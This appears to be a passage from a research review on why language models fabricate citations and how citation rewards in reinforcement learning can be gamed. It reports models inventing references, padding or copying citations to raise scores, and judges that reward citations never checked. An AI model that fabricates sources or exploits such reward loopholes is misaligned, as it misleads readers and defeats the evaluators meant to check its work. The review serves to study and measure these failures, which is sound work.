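| Quote the source word for word | Show that the page contains the evidence | Quote a genuine sentence that doesn't settle the claim |

Independence is the hardest of these to check. Two local news sites may both say the Harrow Bridge opened in 1931 because they copied the date from the same council leaflet. A program that compares web addresses will count them as two sources.

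Repeating a citation is often legitimate, since one good page can support many sentences. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), GPT-5.4 searched the web and answered 129 everyday queries. Its answers had a median of 29 citation markers but only six different documents. Counting different documents is therefore a better way to measure the breadth of the evidence than counting markers.

A required format can also lead a model to invent details. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models without web search to supply the missing reference for each of 69 passages from medical papers, including authors, journal, year and an identifier. When the models named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the list of authors only 51.7%. When the list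 was wrong, the model had typically given the correct first author and made up the rest.

### What a request for sources does

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercially available models questions with and without a request for references. The 3,030 answers given without the request contained no formal citations. When the prompt requested references, the share of citations that were fabricated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Naser concludes that the prompt induces the fabrication, which is true almost by definition, since an answer without citations can't contain fabricated ones.

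In prompts that asked for "recent and influential" work, 74.1% of the citations were false, compared with 55.0% in prompts that asked for "seminal and foundational" work. All ten models did worse on recent work, which their training data probably covers less well.

### A pre-registered test of fabricated citations

Naboulsi tested more directly whether a demand for citations affects models differently before and after post-training, which turns a base model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. He registered his hypotheses and analysis plan in May 2026, before any model had answered a question.

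The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third are about well-known works, and another third are about obscure but real works that have been cited 2 to 49 times. The rest are about works that don't exist, so any citation given for these must be false.

Twelve checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, answered every question. They came from three families with 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each saved at four stages of training. Every question went to each checkpoint in four forms:

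- the question alone
- with a request for at least two academic citations in standard format
- with an instruction to admit uncertainty rather than guess at a source
- with a request for a detailed answer of at least three paragraphs, without any mention of sources

This produced 43,200 answers. An answer counted as fabricating if any of its citations was false. An answer without citations counted as honest.

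| Checkpoints | Question alone | Two citations requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (3) | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained (9) | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The study's main result is the 47.8-point difference between the two changes. The base models mostly stopped citing when asked for citations, so their fall doesn't show that they were being careful.

Naboulsi had registered 23 checkpoints but at first collected only these twelve. He later added three more, including a base and a post-trained version of Qwen2.5-72B. With all fifteen, the difference was 41.5 points. The rise among post-trained models hardly changed, but the Qwen base model behaved like a post-trained one, rising from 47.8% to 71.7%, and the paper does not explain why.

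The scoring rule accounts for some of the increase, because an answer fails if any of its citations is false. Suppose each citation has a 40% chance of being false, independently of the others. An answer with one citation fails 40% of the time, and an answer with two fails 64% of the time, even though the model is no less reliable. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations in the fifteen-checkpoint analysis, the odds ratio fell from 6.75 to 2.28. But the request for citations also causes the extra citations, so the adjustment can't neatly separate the effect of more citations from a decline in their accuracy.

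### Separating the request from the length of the answer

A request for sources might raise fabrication just by making the model write longer answers, which have more room for citations. The request for three paragraphs tests this. Among the post-trained checkpoints, the estimated fabrication rate was 73.8% when the prompt asked for citations and 45.5% when it asked for three paragraphs, a gap of 28.4 points.

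The gap was only 12.6 points under the original plan, in which a program looked up each citation in databases and an LLM judge with web search reviewed only those the program had failed to confirm. When Naboulsi checked 20 of the confirmed citations by hand, eight were false. He then had the judge review 6,852 confirmed citations that could change a result, and it marked 26.8% of them as fabricated. These corrections produced the larger gap because more of them affected answers to the citation request.

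Even the smaller, more cautious figure suggests that the request itself has an effect. In the unadjusted results, however, questions about works that don't exist were an exception. On those questions, asking for length produced more fabricated answers than asking for citations did (68.1% against 60.8%, with base and post-trained models combined).

The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparisons. In one sample checked against Naboulsi's own labels, 80% of the judge's "fabricated" verdicts were correct. The judge also began to label more citations as fabricated partway through the run. The main test showed no clear sign that this shift affected some prompts more than others.

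### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi reasoned that a model that fabricates only because it can't recall a source should behave much the same on obscure works as on nonexistent ones. If training had rewarded fabrication, the increase should be largest on obscure works, where a real source exists but the model probably can't recall it.

Fabrication rose sharply on those questions, but not clearly more than on questions about well-known works. With twelve checkpoints, the odds of fabrication rose by an extra factor of 1.09 per stage of training (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21), but the design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen checkpoints, that chance was 83% and the estimate fell to 0.93, slightly opposite to the predicted direction.

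The timing of the rise is also awkward for an explanation based on rewards. These are the shares of answers with a fabricated citation, across all questions and prompts (Tülu 3 is a further-trained version of Llama 3.1):

| Family | Base | After imitating example answers | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 3.3% | 34.1% | 49.4% | 48.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 9.4% | 35.6% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
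| Tülu 3 70B | 9.0% | 28.5% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

Most of the increase came while the models were learning to imitate example answers, before they were trained on preferences between answers. Preference training then added 12 to 16 points. Rewards may have contributed to the earlier increase too, if the examples came from models that had already learned to please graders, but the study can't show that.

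### Inside the model, and inside a careless grader

In a third experiment, Naboulsi looked for signs of fabrication in the internal activations of Tülu 3 8B. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones, using 4,026 general statements, then applied it to the model's citations. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random fabricated citation above a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. This classifier scored 0.434, no better than versions trained on shuffled labels. Another classifier, trained on citations, scored 0.886 on citations from questions that were not in its training data.

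The activations therefore contain some information about whether a reference is fabricated, at least in this small model. That information may help flag doubtful references, but it doesn't mean that the model represents them as false.

The last experiment tested whether a careless grader would favour the post-trained models. Naboulsi built a preference model that scored answers on four surface features of their citations: number, standard formatting, plausible authors and plausible venues. It did not check whether the citations existed. In pairs of answers from the OLMo 2 base model and its final release, it scored the final release higher 86% of the time.

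The grader's preference for the final release was almost entirely a preference for more citations. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, it favoured the final release only 51.6% of the time, counting each tie as half a win, and 856 of those 904 pairs were ties. A grader like this would reward a model for citing more. Naboulsi didn't examine a reward model that any developer had used, so the experiment shows only that such a reward is possible.

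### Reward hacking or obedience

Naboulsi's verdict remains "possibly, but not proven" mainly because the models may just have been following instructions. A model told to give two citations when it can recall none has to make them up to comply. The length control rules out only longer answers as an explanation, so it doesn't address this one.

Models may also invent references because they learned to cite in settings where they could search. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) tested open models on research-level mathematics without internet access. The 2026 versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen cited far more than their 2025 predecessors and gave more false references per answer. The share of references that were false didn't always rise, and for the largest Qwen models it fell from 22.2% to 14.7%. The paper suggests that the newer models had learned to retrieve references and kept producing them when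 they had no search tool. If models invent references for this reason, or because they are following an instruction to cite, training need not have rewarded fabrication.

### What changes when the model can search

None of Naboulsi's models could search, and each prompt contained only the question and at most one extra instruction. The models were open-weight, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, and a planned test of closed models never took place. The 47.8-point result therefore comes from fairly small, old models answering from memory, and is weak evidence of how often a current search agent invents a web address.

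Models cite much more accurately when they can search. In *MagTrace* (2026), a study of magnetic materials, a citation passed if the paper existed, met the study's criteria and supported the claim. The score was 0.425 for answers from memory, 0.812 after a single search and 0.867 for a full research agent. Without search, 17% of the citations with a readable abstract contradicted the claim, compared with 5% after one search and 7% for the agent. When the systems with search cited a paper that didn't support a claim, its abstract more often failed to address the claim than contradicted it.

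Amani and colleagues likewise found that only 1–2% of citations were hallucinated in their data on ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek with web search. So a search agent that has to cite something rarely needs to invent a source. It is easier to cite a real page on the right subject, which will pass a check that the page exists.

### Asking for more sources

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, varied the number of references directly. They asked nine open models for 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 computer science topics, from memory. The share with a correct title fell in every model as the number rose. Three of the models:

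| Model | 5 requested | 10 requested | 15 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8% | 43.4% | 40.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 52.7% | 42.5% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 55.2% | 43.1% | 34.4% |

For Mistral Small, these percentages amount to about 2.6 correct titles and 2.4 wrong ones in a list of five, and 5.1 correct and 9.9 wrong in a list of fifteen, so about three quarters of the ten extra titles were wrong. The number of fully correct references, which also have the right authors, year and venue, rose only from 0.25 per list to 0.29. The first two references in a list were the most accurate, as one would expect if models start with the works they have memorized best.

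However, *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of citations requested had no consistent effect on fabrication across 13 models. It tested different models, and the effect may depend on how many works on a topic a model can recall before it starts guessing.

Even an upper limit on citations can act as a target. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose from 30 supplied papers and could cite at most ten. They cited between 9.6 and 10.0 on average. Without the limit, they cited 22 to 27. Invented references made up at most 1.2% of any model's references in the main experiment, so a high count does much less harm when the model is given real papers.

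In *Depth and Autonomy*, Sanaei and Rajabzadeh (2025) report that a model invented about five pieces of evidence when asked for 0 to 10, even though it could have given none. When asked for 1 to 10, it invented about seven, so requiring at least one piece added only about two.

For answers that use web search, the closest evidence comes from Seo and colleagues, who compared answers with few and many citations. Answers with more citations misreported their sources less often but relied on unsuitable sources more often. Nobody had set how many citations each answer should have, so the pattern may be due to the questions rather than the number of citations. Nobody seems to have varied the number of sources a web search agent must cite and then checked whether the pages support its claims.

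For now, a fixed minimum number of sources is hard to justify for every kind of claim. If the county's engineering survey gives the length of the Harrow Bridge, two more websites that repeat the figure add little. Asking for several sources makes more sense for a disputed estimate of repair costs.

### Asking for smaller pieces of evidence

"Sentence-level citation" can mean a citation after every sentence of the answer, or a citation to a single sentence of the source. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind. They gave four models a complete document divided into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. The models answered 585 questions without needing to search, and cited the blocks that supported each statement.

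Citation F1 was lowest with small blocks. When Wang and colleagues compared statements that cited similar amounts of text, blocks of four to eight sentences did best in 12 of 16 comparisons, and larger blocks in the other four. The best size beat the smallest available one by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%. Correctness hardly moved. Over all statements, the results were:

| Model | Best block size | Gain in citation F1 over single sentences | Correctness, single sentences | Correctness, best block size |
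|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 sentences | 27.8% | 0.631 | 0.617 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 32 sentences | 58.8% | 0.564 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 sentences | 25.5% | 0.719 | 0.724 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 16 sentences | 18.2% | 0.590 | 0.616 |

The scoring favours larger blocks, however, because a block counts as precise if any part of it is relevant. Suppose a model cites 16 consecutive sentences, of which three support the statement. Its precision is 3/16, or 19%, if it cites each sentence separately, but 100% if it cites them all as a single block.

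Wang and colleagues reply that recall is scored on all the cited text together, so dividing the text into blocks can't inflate it directly. In 15 of 16 comparisons, recall peaked at a block size below the largest available. That is good evidence against very large blocks, but it doesn't show how much of the gain from small to medium blocks is real.

Comparing only statements that cite similar amounts of text creates another problem. Llama 3.3 70B gained 79% among statements that cited 8 to 15 sentences. Such a statement has exactly one citation when the blocks are eight sentences long, but at least eight when each sentence is cited separately, and statements that need so many citations are probably harder to support. In a fairer test, the researchers chose a block size for each type of question using half of the data and applied it to the other half. F1 was 16% to 30% higher than with single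 sentences, though the lenient measure of precision still contributes to that gain.

Still, a single sentence can be too little. In one example, a model correctly answered a question about a relative of Alberic III, but cited only the sentence that named him and not the one that gave the relationship. A rule that requires a quotation could allow several consecutive sentences, but the reader would then have more text to search. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how long people take to check citations of different lengths.

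### Permission to say that no source was found

An obvious way to relieve the pressure is to let the model abstain. Naboulsi's instruction to admit uncertainty reduced fabrication on all three kinds of question (base and post-trained checkpoints combined):

| Questions about | Question alone | Uncertainty allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known works | 16.2% | 11.4% |
| Obscure works | 29.4% | 8.2% |
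| Nonexistent works | 55.0% | 13.9% |

The share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%, yet the paper describes the abstention rate as near zero. Both can be true if the models mostly left out citations without saying they were unsure. In that case, readers got fewer false references but no warning that the evidence was missing. The instruction also worked much better for some checkpoints than for others.

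Naboulsi never combined this permission with the demand for two citations, so his study doesn't show whether it offsets that demand. Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) come closer to testing this in *LegalCiteBench*. They asked models, without search, to name the cases that real US court opinions had cited, and then added an instruction to abstain when uncertain. Among Qwen3-14B's low-scoring answers, the share that named a specific case or citation fell from 89.8% to 69.9%. The number of correct citations didn't improve, as expected, since permission to abstain can't help a model remember a case. The benchmark also counts a relevant case as wrong if the court didn't cite it, so some of these answers may have been more useful than their scores suggest.

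Sanaei and Rajabzadeh got a stronger result by giving models an explicit option to abstain, which almost eliminated the invented evidence. The effect's size evidently depends on the task and the model, and perhaps on whether abstaining is one of the listed answers or only suggested.

Some models decline to provide references even when the prompt doesn't offer that option. In Topaz and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9%, while the other 24 models declined less than 3% of the time. Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate across all responses, including those where it declined, at 10.2%, but 21.3% of the references it supplied were false. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, had a fabrication rate of 13.0%.

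Whether Opus 4.8 did better depends on the penalty for a false reference. It named a real paper in at most 37.7% of its responses, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in at least 76.6%. If a real paper earns one point and a refusal earns zero, Opus 4.8 scores higher only if a false reference loses about 14 points or more. The comparison may make Sonnet 4.5 look better than it was, because nobody checked whether the real papers supported the passages.

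A workable rule would require the system to cite two sources or state plainly how many it found and which claims they don't support. To keep models from abstaining on every question, the evaluator can mix questions that have good sources with questions that have none, as Naboulsi did, and report the abstention rate for each. Models should lose points for abstaining when good sources exist and earn points for abstaining when there are none.

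## Training models on citation rewards

Points for citing or abstaining change how a model behaves only if a developer trains the model on them. Reinforcement learning turns the score into the target by using it as the reward. The five projects whose formulas appear below all use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to the same question and a program compares each answer's reward only with the others in the group:

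advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If four answers score 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, the last has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training reinforces whatever set the last answer apart, which could be better evidence or more copying. Scores of 0.04 and 0.08 in place of 0.4 and 0.8 would have the same effect, because the advantage is divided by the standard deviation. If all four answers tie, the model learns nothing from the question.

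### A reward for references that exist

Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a Stanford course project from 2026, rewarded a model for citing references that exist. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered medical questions from memory. A program looked up each reference in Crossref and OpenAlex, two databases of scholarly work, and computed

R = (valid − 2 × invalid) ÷ N − 0.1 × k ÷ S

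N is the number of references, S the number of sentences, and k the number of sentences without a citation. An answer with no references gets −1.

The formula's penalty for an invented reference is twice its reward for a real one, so more than two thirds of the references in a list must be real for the list to score above zero. The last term discourages uncited sentences. Goyal added the −1 so that the model could not avoid the penalties by citing nothing. The rewards below assume that every sentence has a citation, unless the answer has no references at all.

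| Answer | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two references, both real | 2 ÷ 2 | 1.00 |
| Seven references, five real | (5 − 4) ÷ 7 | 0.14 |
| No references | fixed | −1.00 |
| Seven references, one real | (1 − 12) ÷ 7 | −1.57 |

An answer with two safe references scores higher than one with seven references, five of them real, because dividing by the number of references removes any benefit from citing more. Leaving every sentence uncited would lower the score of the answer with the shorter list by only 0.1. It is debatable whether this counts as gaming, since a reader who can't tell which two references are invented may be better off with the shorter list.

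The −1 penalty for citing nothing does not remove the incentive to omit references. An answer with no references still scores higher than one in which fewer than a third of the references are real, and the untrained model's lists were far worse than that. Its average reward was −1.56, and the best trained version reached only −1.31, so both would have scored higher with no references. The model did not learn to omit them, however. GRPO can reinforce only sampled answers, of which there were four per question here, and answers without references were probably very rare.

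Training reduced the share of fabricated references from 85.5% to 76.7%. Goyal tested each version on 40 questions from a different dataset, with four answers to each. The average number of real references per answer rose from about 1.0 to 1.8, while fabricated ones fell from about 6.2 to 5.9. The reward rose on 30 of the 40 questions, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But Goyal used the same questions to choose the best of several saved versions, so the true rate is probably slightly higher than 76.7%. By the end of training, the rate had risen to 79.7%. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters fabricated 68.5% of its references without this training.

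### What the audit for gaming covered

Goyal then looked for six signs that the model had gamed the reward.

| Sign | Before training | Best version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of citations going to the five most reused references | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Duplicate references within an answer | about 10% | about 10% |
| Citation numbers that don't match the reference list | 0% | 0% |
| Sentences with four or more citations | 0 | 0 |
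| References per answer with a positive reward (all answers) | 2.5 (7.2) | 7.5 (7.7) |
| Answers with the lowest scores, all references fabricated | 39% | 28% |

Goyal considers the last two the most decisive. Answers with a positive reward contained few citations before training and as many as the rest afterwards. But only three of the 160 answers (1.9%) had a positive reward before training, and only four (2.5%) did afterwards. The fall in fully fabricated answers is much better evidence that the improvement was real.

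None of the six checks measures whether the references are relevant. The trained model cited famous sources more often, with mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rising from 68 to 89. This helped on a question about irritable bowel syndrome, where five of its nine references were real, compared with two of the untrained model's eight. But on a question about how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study of that effect, while the trained model cited better-known papers on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. The reward also fell on this question, by more than on any other, so the example shows a habit learned on other questions making an answer worse, rather than a worse answer earning a higher reward. Goyal did not measure relevance across the whole test, so nobody knows how often training made the references less relevant.

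The share of the model's references that included a DOI, a publication's permanent identifier, also fell from 54% to 14%. Goyal takes this as the model learning not to invent DOIs, which is plausible, but readers got fewer links of any kind.

Goyal calls the lookup an "unspoofable" signal. It may be hard to pass off a nonexistent paper as real, but the evidence is limited. The lookup accepted no fakes in a test on 47 references, but the published error rates imply that only about nine of those were fake. Goyal acknowledges that a model can also exploit the reward by citing real papers for claims they don't support.

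A reward for appearance is even weaker, because an invented case can look as convincing as a real one. *Better Call Reward* (2026) examines a reward for legal-looking text and reports strategic abstention. It rates 89.3% of the citations produced after training as implausible.

### Validity and support in one score

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained a deep research agent with 8 billion parameters that can search the web and scientific papers. Each passage it retrieves has an identifier, and the agent cites by wrapping a claim in a tag with that identifier. The citation reward is

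0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of cited identifiers that are valid

For the first part, an LLM judge scores each claim for recall and precision. Recall is 1 if the cited text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Precision is 1 if the cited text is relevant and 0 if it isn't. An uncited sentence gets full marks if it needs no citation and an F1 of zero if it does. The second part addresses fabrication by counting an identifier as valid only if the search returned it.

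With a judge that makes no mistakes, different answers would score as follows.

| Answer | Average F1 | Valid identifiers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim fully supported | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Five unsupported claims with citations, and fifteen sentences that need none | 0.75 | 100% | 0.85 |
| Every claim partly supported | 0.67 | 100% | 0.80 |
| No citations, and nothing that needs one | 1.00 | none | 0.60 |
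| Every claim cited, none supported | 0 | 100% | 0.40 |

An answer whose citations support nothing still earns 0.4, but this has no effect once every answer in a group uses valid identifiers, because GRPO subtracts the reward they all share. The filler in the second row is a bigger weakness, because introductions, transitions and summaries raise the average without adding evidence. The citation reward depends on the rest of the training to limit them.

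The precision score has almost no effect on F1. If the cited text gives no support, F1 is zero whatever the precision. If it gives at least some support, it is almost certainly relevant, so precision is 1. The judge reads all the passages cited for a claim together, so padding a good citation with nine useless passages doesn't lower the score. If the agent can't identify which passage contains the fact, citing them all improves its chances of a high score.

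*DEEPRUBRIC*, which also trained an agent with 8 billion parameters, keeps the 0.6 and 0.4 but changes what the 0.4 pays for:

format score = v × m × (0.7 + 0.1 × d + 0.2 × n)

Here v is the share of valid identifiers, and m is the share of cited claims longer than a few words, which stops the agent from wrapping a citation around a stray word. d is higher when citations are spread evenly through the answer, and n rises with the number of different sources, up to six. Both d and n reward how the citations look. An answer whose citations support nothing earns about 0.3 if it cites one source, and up to 0.4 if it cites six at regular intervals. The higher reward for more sources works like a mild minimum evidence requirement.

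The judge's instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* also favour copying. They define a statement as fully supported when most of its information comes from the passage and the two are "almost identical". A claim that combines two findings in the agent's own words could score lower than a sentence copied from the page.

### Criteria that change during training

The citation formula is only part of DR Tulu's reward. The main part is a rubric, a list of criteria specific to each question. An LLM judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. A language model writes the first criteria from web search results. During training, it compares the agent's eight answers to a question and adds criteria for strengths and faults that the existing list misses. For example, Shao and colleagues say that a new criterion can penalise verbatim copying done to raise citation precision.

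They don't report how often the agent copied, or how much the new criteria reduced copying. They demonstrate the evolving rubric on a different fault, irrelevant Python code, which appeared in some answers when they trained a model without search on a single request for a survey paper. The rubric began to penalise the code, which became less common than in a run with a fixed rubric.

An evolving rubric can catch a trick while it is spreading, but probably not once every answer uses it. To limit costs, the method keeps at most five of the added criteria per question, choosing those on which the answers' scores differ most, and drops any on which all the answers score the same. The instructions for writing criteria also exclude faults that every answer shares. The program would therefore keep a criterion against copying sources if one answer in eight copied, but delete it if all eight did.

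Shao and colleagues switched off the citation reward after 650 training steps because it had stopped improving results and its many calls to the judge slowed training. They switched it back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000 because citation performance had dropped. The final results, together with the scores *DEEPRUBRIC* reports for earlier versions, show roughly what happened on a benchmark of questions about scientific literature.

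| Version of DR Tulu | Citation precision | Citation recall | Content criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 65.3% | 51.6% | 81.4% |
| Step 1,000 | 90.6% | 76.1% | 84.8% |
| Step 1,900 | 88.6% | 73.7% | 89.6% |
| Final | 90.5% | 71.6% | 92.4% |

Both citation scores rose steeply at first. Citation recall then fell by 4.5 points while the content score kept rising, and recall was still below its earlier level after the citation reward was reintroduced. The benchmark has only 100 questions, so changes of a point or two may be noise. The overall pattern is what one would expect if the agent kept improving at what the reward measured and got worse at the rest.

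A more controlled test seems to point the other way. Shao and colleagues took the version from step 650 and trained two copies to step 1,300, one with the citation reward and one without. The copy with the reward averaged 60.6 on the benchmarks and the copy without it averaged 61.2, so dropping the reward did no visible harm. But this test covers 650 steps, whereas the reward was off for 2,700 in the main run, and a habit the agent has already learned may take a long time to fade.

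### A penalty for redundant citations

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, designed a reward with citation padding in mind. Their agent answers questions that require several facts from Wikipedia and lists the passages it relied on. An LLM judge, which knows the right answer, scores the list for coverage, the share of the necessary evidence it contains, and for redundancy. The redundancy score is there to stop the agent from citing every passage it retrieved. The three parts combine as

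advantage = 2 × outcome + 3 × coverage − 1 × redundancy

Before adding up the parts of the reward, the program rescales each one within the group of sixteen answers by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. This keeps a part with large numbers from dominating the total, but it also removes information about how far apart the answers' scores were.

Suppose all sixteen answers are correct. Eight are padded with citations to every retrieved passage, so they have full coverage and maximum redundancy. The other eight cite selectively and have 95% coverage and no redundancy. After rescaling, the padded answers get +1 for both coverage and redundancy, and the selective ones get −1 for both. Because coverage has three times the weight of the redundancy penalty, the padded answers score 3 − 1 = +2 and the selective ones −2. The penalty changes the result only if padding adds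 no coverage, in which case the selective answers score +1 and the padded ones −1. Real groups are more varied, but the weights clearly favour citing an extra passage just in case.

The same arithmetic can favour wrong answers. For example, half the answers in a group might be correct but have slightly poorer coverage, while the other half cite better evidence but misread it. If redundancy is equal, the wrong answers score +1 and the correct ones −1.

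The main experiments in the paper vary the reward for abstaining, not the citation terms. A search agent usually gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so it loses nothing by guessing. To discourage guessing, Zhang, Fan and colleagues added a small fixed reward for abstaining. With that reward set at 0.05, a model with no prior training in search abstained on 99.9% of the questions and answered none correctly, probably in part because the training method divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. When every other answer in the group is wrong, which is common early in training, a reward of 0.05 for abstaining gives the same advantage as a reward of 1. A model that had first learned to search from worked examples abstained on only 23.9% of questions, even with a reward of 0.2 for abstaining.

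The paper's remedy is to give a larger reward for abstaining on questions that the model usually gets wrong. In the best-performing setting, this reward starts at 1 − p^0.2, where p is the probability that an earlier version of the model answered the question correctly. The reward is therefore 0.45 for a question with a 5% success rate and 0.13 for one with a 50% rate. The program then lowers the reward if the model abstains too often overall and raises it if the model abstains too rarely.

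| Reward for abstaining (model already trained to search) | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Adjusted to the question | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

With the adjusted reward, the model gave far fewer wrong answers, but its rate of correct answers fell by 2.3 points. These figures measure only the answers, not whether the citations improved.

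### Evidence that has to connect

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, introduced a reward called CaRR for questions that hide several names. An invented example is "Who designed the bridge that features in the first novel of a writer born in a certain mining town?" A language model splits the question into single facts, here that the writer was born in the town, that the novel features the bridge, and that the engineer designed the bridge. A fact counts only if it passes three checks in turn:

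- The answer names everyone and everything that the fact involves.
- The text of the cited pages, as the agent saw it during its search, supports the fact.
- Other supported facts link it to the final answer.

The citation-aware part of the reward is the share of facts that pass all three checks. Suppose the agent names the right engineer and documents the writer's birthplace, but finds no evidence that the novel features the bridge. Two of the three facts have support, but only one counts, because nothing connects the birthplace to the engineer.

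The second check blocks several ways of gaming the score. Neither an invented address nor a real page that the agent never retrieved supplies any text. The program reads at most 20 cited pages, so the agent can't raise its score by citing a huge number. However, the check doesn't require each citation to appear next to the claim it supports, and it doesn't penalize padding up to the limit. The agents cited only about four pages per answer, so they probably never tested the limit.

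The citation-aware part makes up 30% of the full reward, and only correct answers earn it. The program divides each answer's citation score by the highest in the group, which leaves a gap much like the one in the evolving rubrics. If every answer takes the same shortcut and documents only one fact in three, they tie for the highest score, and every correct one gets the full 30%.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time and retrained a 4-billion-parameter model. The figures below are average accuracy on four sets of difficult search questions.

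| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 30.3% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 28.7% |
| Full CaRR reward | 36.6% |
| Without the check that names are stated | 34.3% |
| Without the check that facts connect | 31.9% |
| Citation-aware reward for wrong answers too | 27.1% |

Removing the connection check lowered performance by 4.7 points. The paper attributes this to gaming, in which the agent learned to find people or places that fitted one fact but were unrelated to the answer. Rewarding evidence behind wrong answers lowered performance even more, to below that of the version trained on correct answers alone. This suggests a risk for designs like the one in *To Answer or to Abstain*, which gives coverage more weight than correctness, although the two projects differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

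The weight of the citation-aware part mattered too. Average accuracy was 30.8% with a weight of 10%, 36.6% with 30%, and 32.4% with 50%.

### Gains outside the reward

As in any test for reward hacking, the useful results come from measures that the training did not optimise.

CaRR has the cleanest comparison, because the researchers trained the same models with and without the citation-aware part of the reward. Including it raised average accuracy by 8.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 6.0 points for the 30-billion-parameter model in tests that allowed twice as much text as training did. Under the training limit, the gains were 5.1 and 2.6 points. The larger model also improved from 39.3 to 42.0 on a benchmark of long research reports that it had not trained for. These tests measure whether answers are right and reports are good. The paper's evidence about sourcing comes from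 the same kind of checks used in training. On those checks, the larger model documented and connected an average of 5.2 of 10.1 facts, compared with 4.0 when only correct answers were rewarded.

DR Tulu has the larger gains in citation quality itself, 25.2 points in precision and 20.0 in recall. These were scored by Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than GPT-4.1 mini, the judge used in training, which makes it less likely that the agent merely learned to score well with one model. Shao and colleagues still suspect some reward hacking of this kind in their project. The training run also combined the rubric, the citation reward and the search tools, so the gains can't be credited to the citation reward alone.

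The project's test on rare genetic diseases is weaker evidence about whether citations support the claims they are attached to. When only a source's title was available, the judge had instructions to accept the source if the title suggested that the paper was relevant, so a relevant title would count as proof of the claim.

In *DEEPRUBRIC*, most of the improvement in citations came before reinforcement learning. Imitating 200 worked examples raised citation precision from 53.7% to 83.9% and recall from 40.3% to 61.4%. Training on the reward then added 7.6 points to precision and 10.8 to recall. If a model cites badly because it has never learned the format, a few good examples may fix this with less effort than a reward, and they are less likely to teach it to exploit loopholes.

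Goyal's gain carried over to a new set of questions, but the same lookup program scored those answers, and only a handful of examples give evidence on relevance. None of the five projects tested whether the cited pages influenced the answer. Proof-of-Use tests this by altering the pages. All the models have 30 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may exploit loopholes that these did not.

A developer can also test a reward before training on it. *DEEPRUBRIC* tested its rubrics by replacing three to five facts in each of 750 reports with false ones. The original report scored higher than the corrupted copy in 93.9% of pairs, compared with 86.8% when the rubric came from a search on the question alone. A developer could test a citation reward in the same way, by shuffling the citations within a report so that they no longer match their claims and checking how far the score drops. Under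 DR Tulu's formula, a report that originally scored 1.0 would still score 0.4, because all the shuffled identifiers would still be valid.

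## What automated judges and users reward

Most of the rewards in the training projects above rely on an LLM judge to decide whether a page supports a claim. People make a similar decision when they vote for one answer over another, and developers use these votes to rank and train models. LLM judges and voters can both reward an answer for looking well sourced, so a system can gain from citations that the judge wrongly accepts or the voter never opens.

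### Eight judges on the same citations

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight LLM judges on one long report covering 25 topics. They planted errors in about 60% of its claims, for example by changing a date or linking to a page on another subject. They changed one claim to say that a Taylor series is a finite sum, although the cited calculus textbook defines it as an infinite sum.

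The report contained 624 pairs of a claim and a cited page. Six models judged whether each page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. A person then reviewed their verdicts and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed. In the final verdicts, 79.3% of the pages were relevant but only 18.4% supported their claims. About 40% of the claims had no planted error, so many of the citations for those claims must have failed too.

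| Judge | Relevance, F1 | Relevance, kappa | Support, F1 | Support, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.580 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 | 0.551 | 0.750 | 0.701 |
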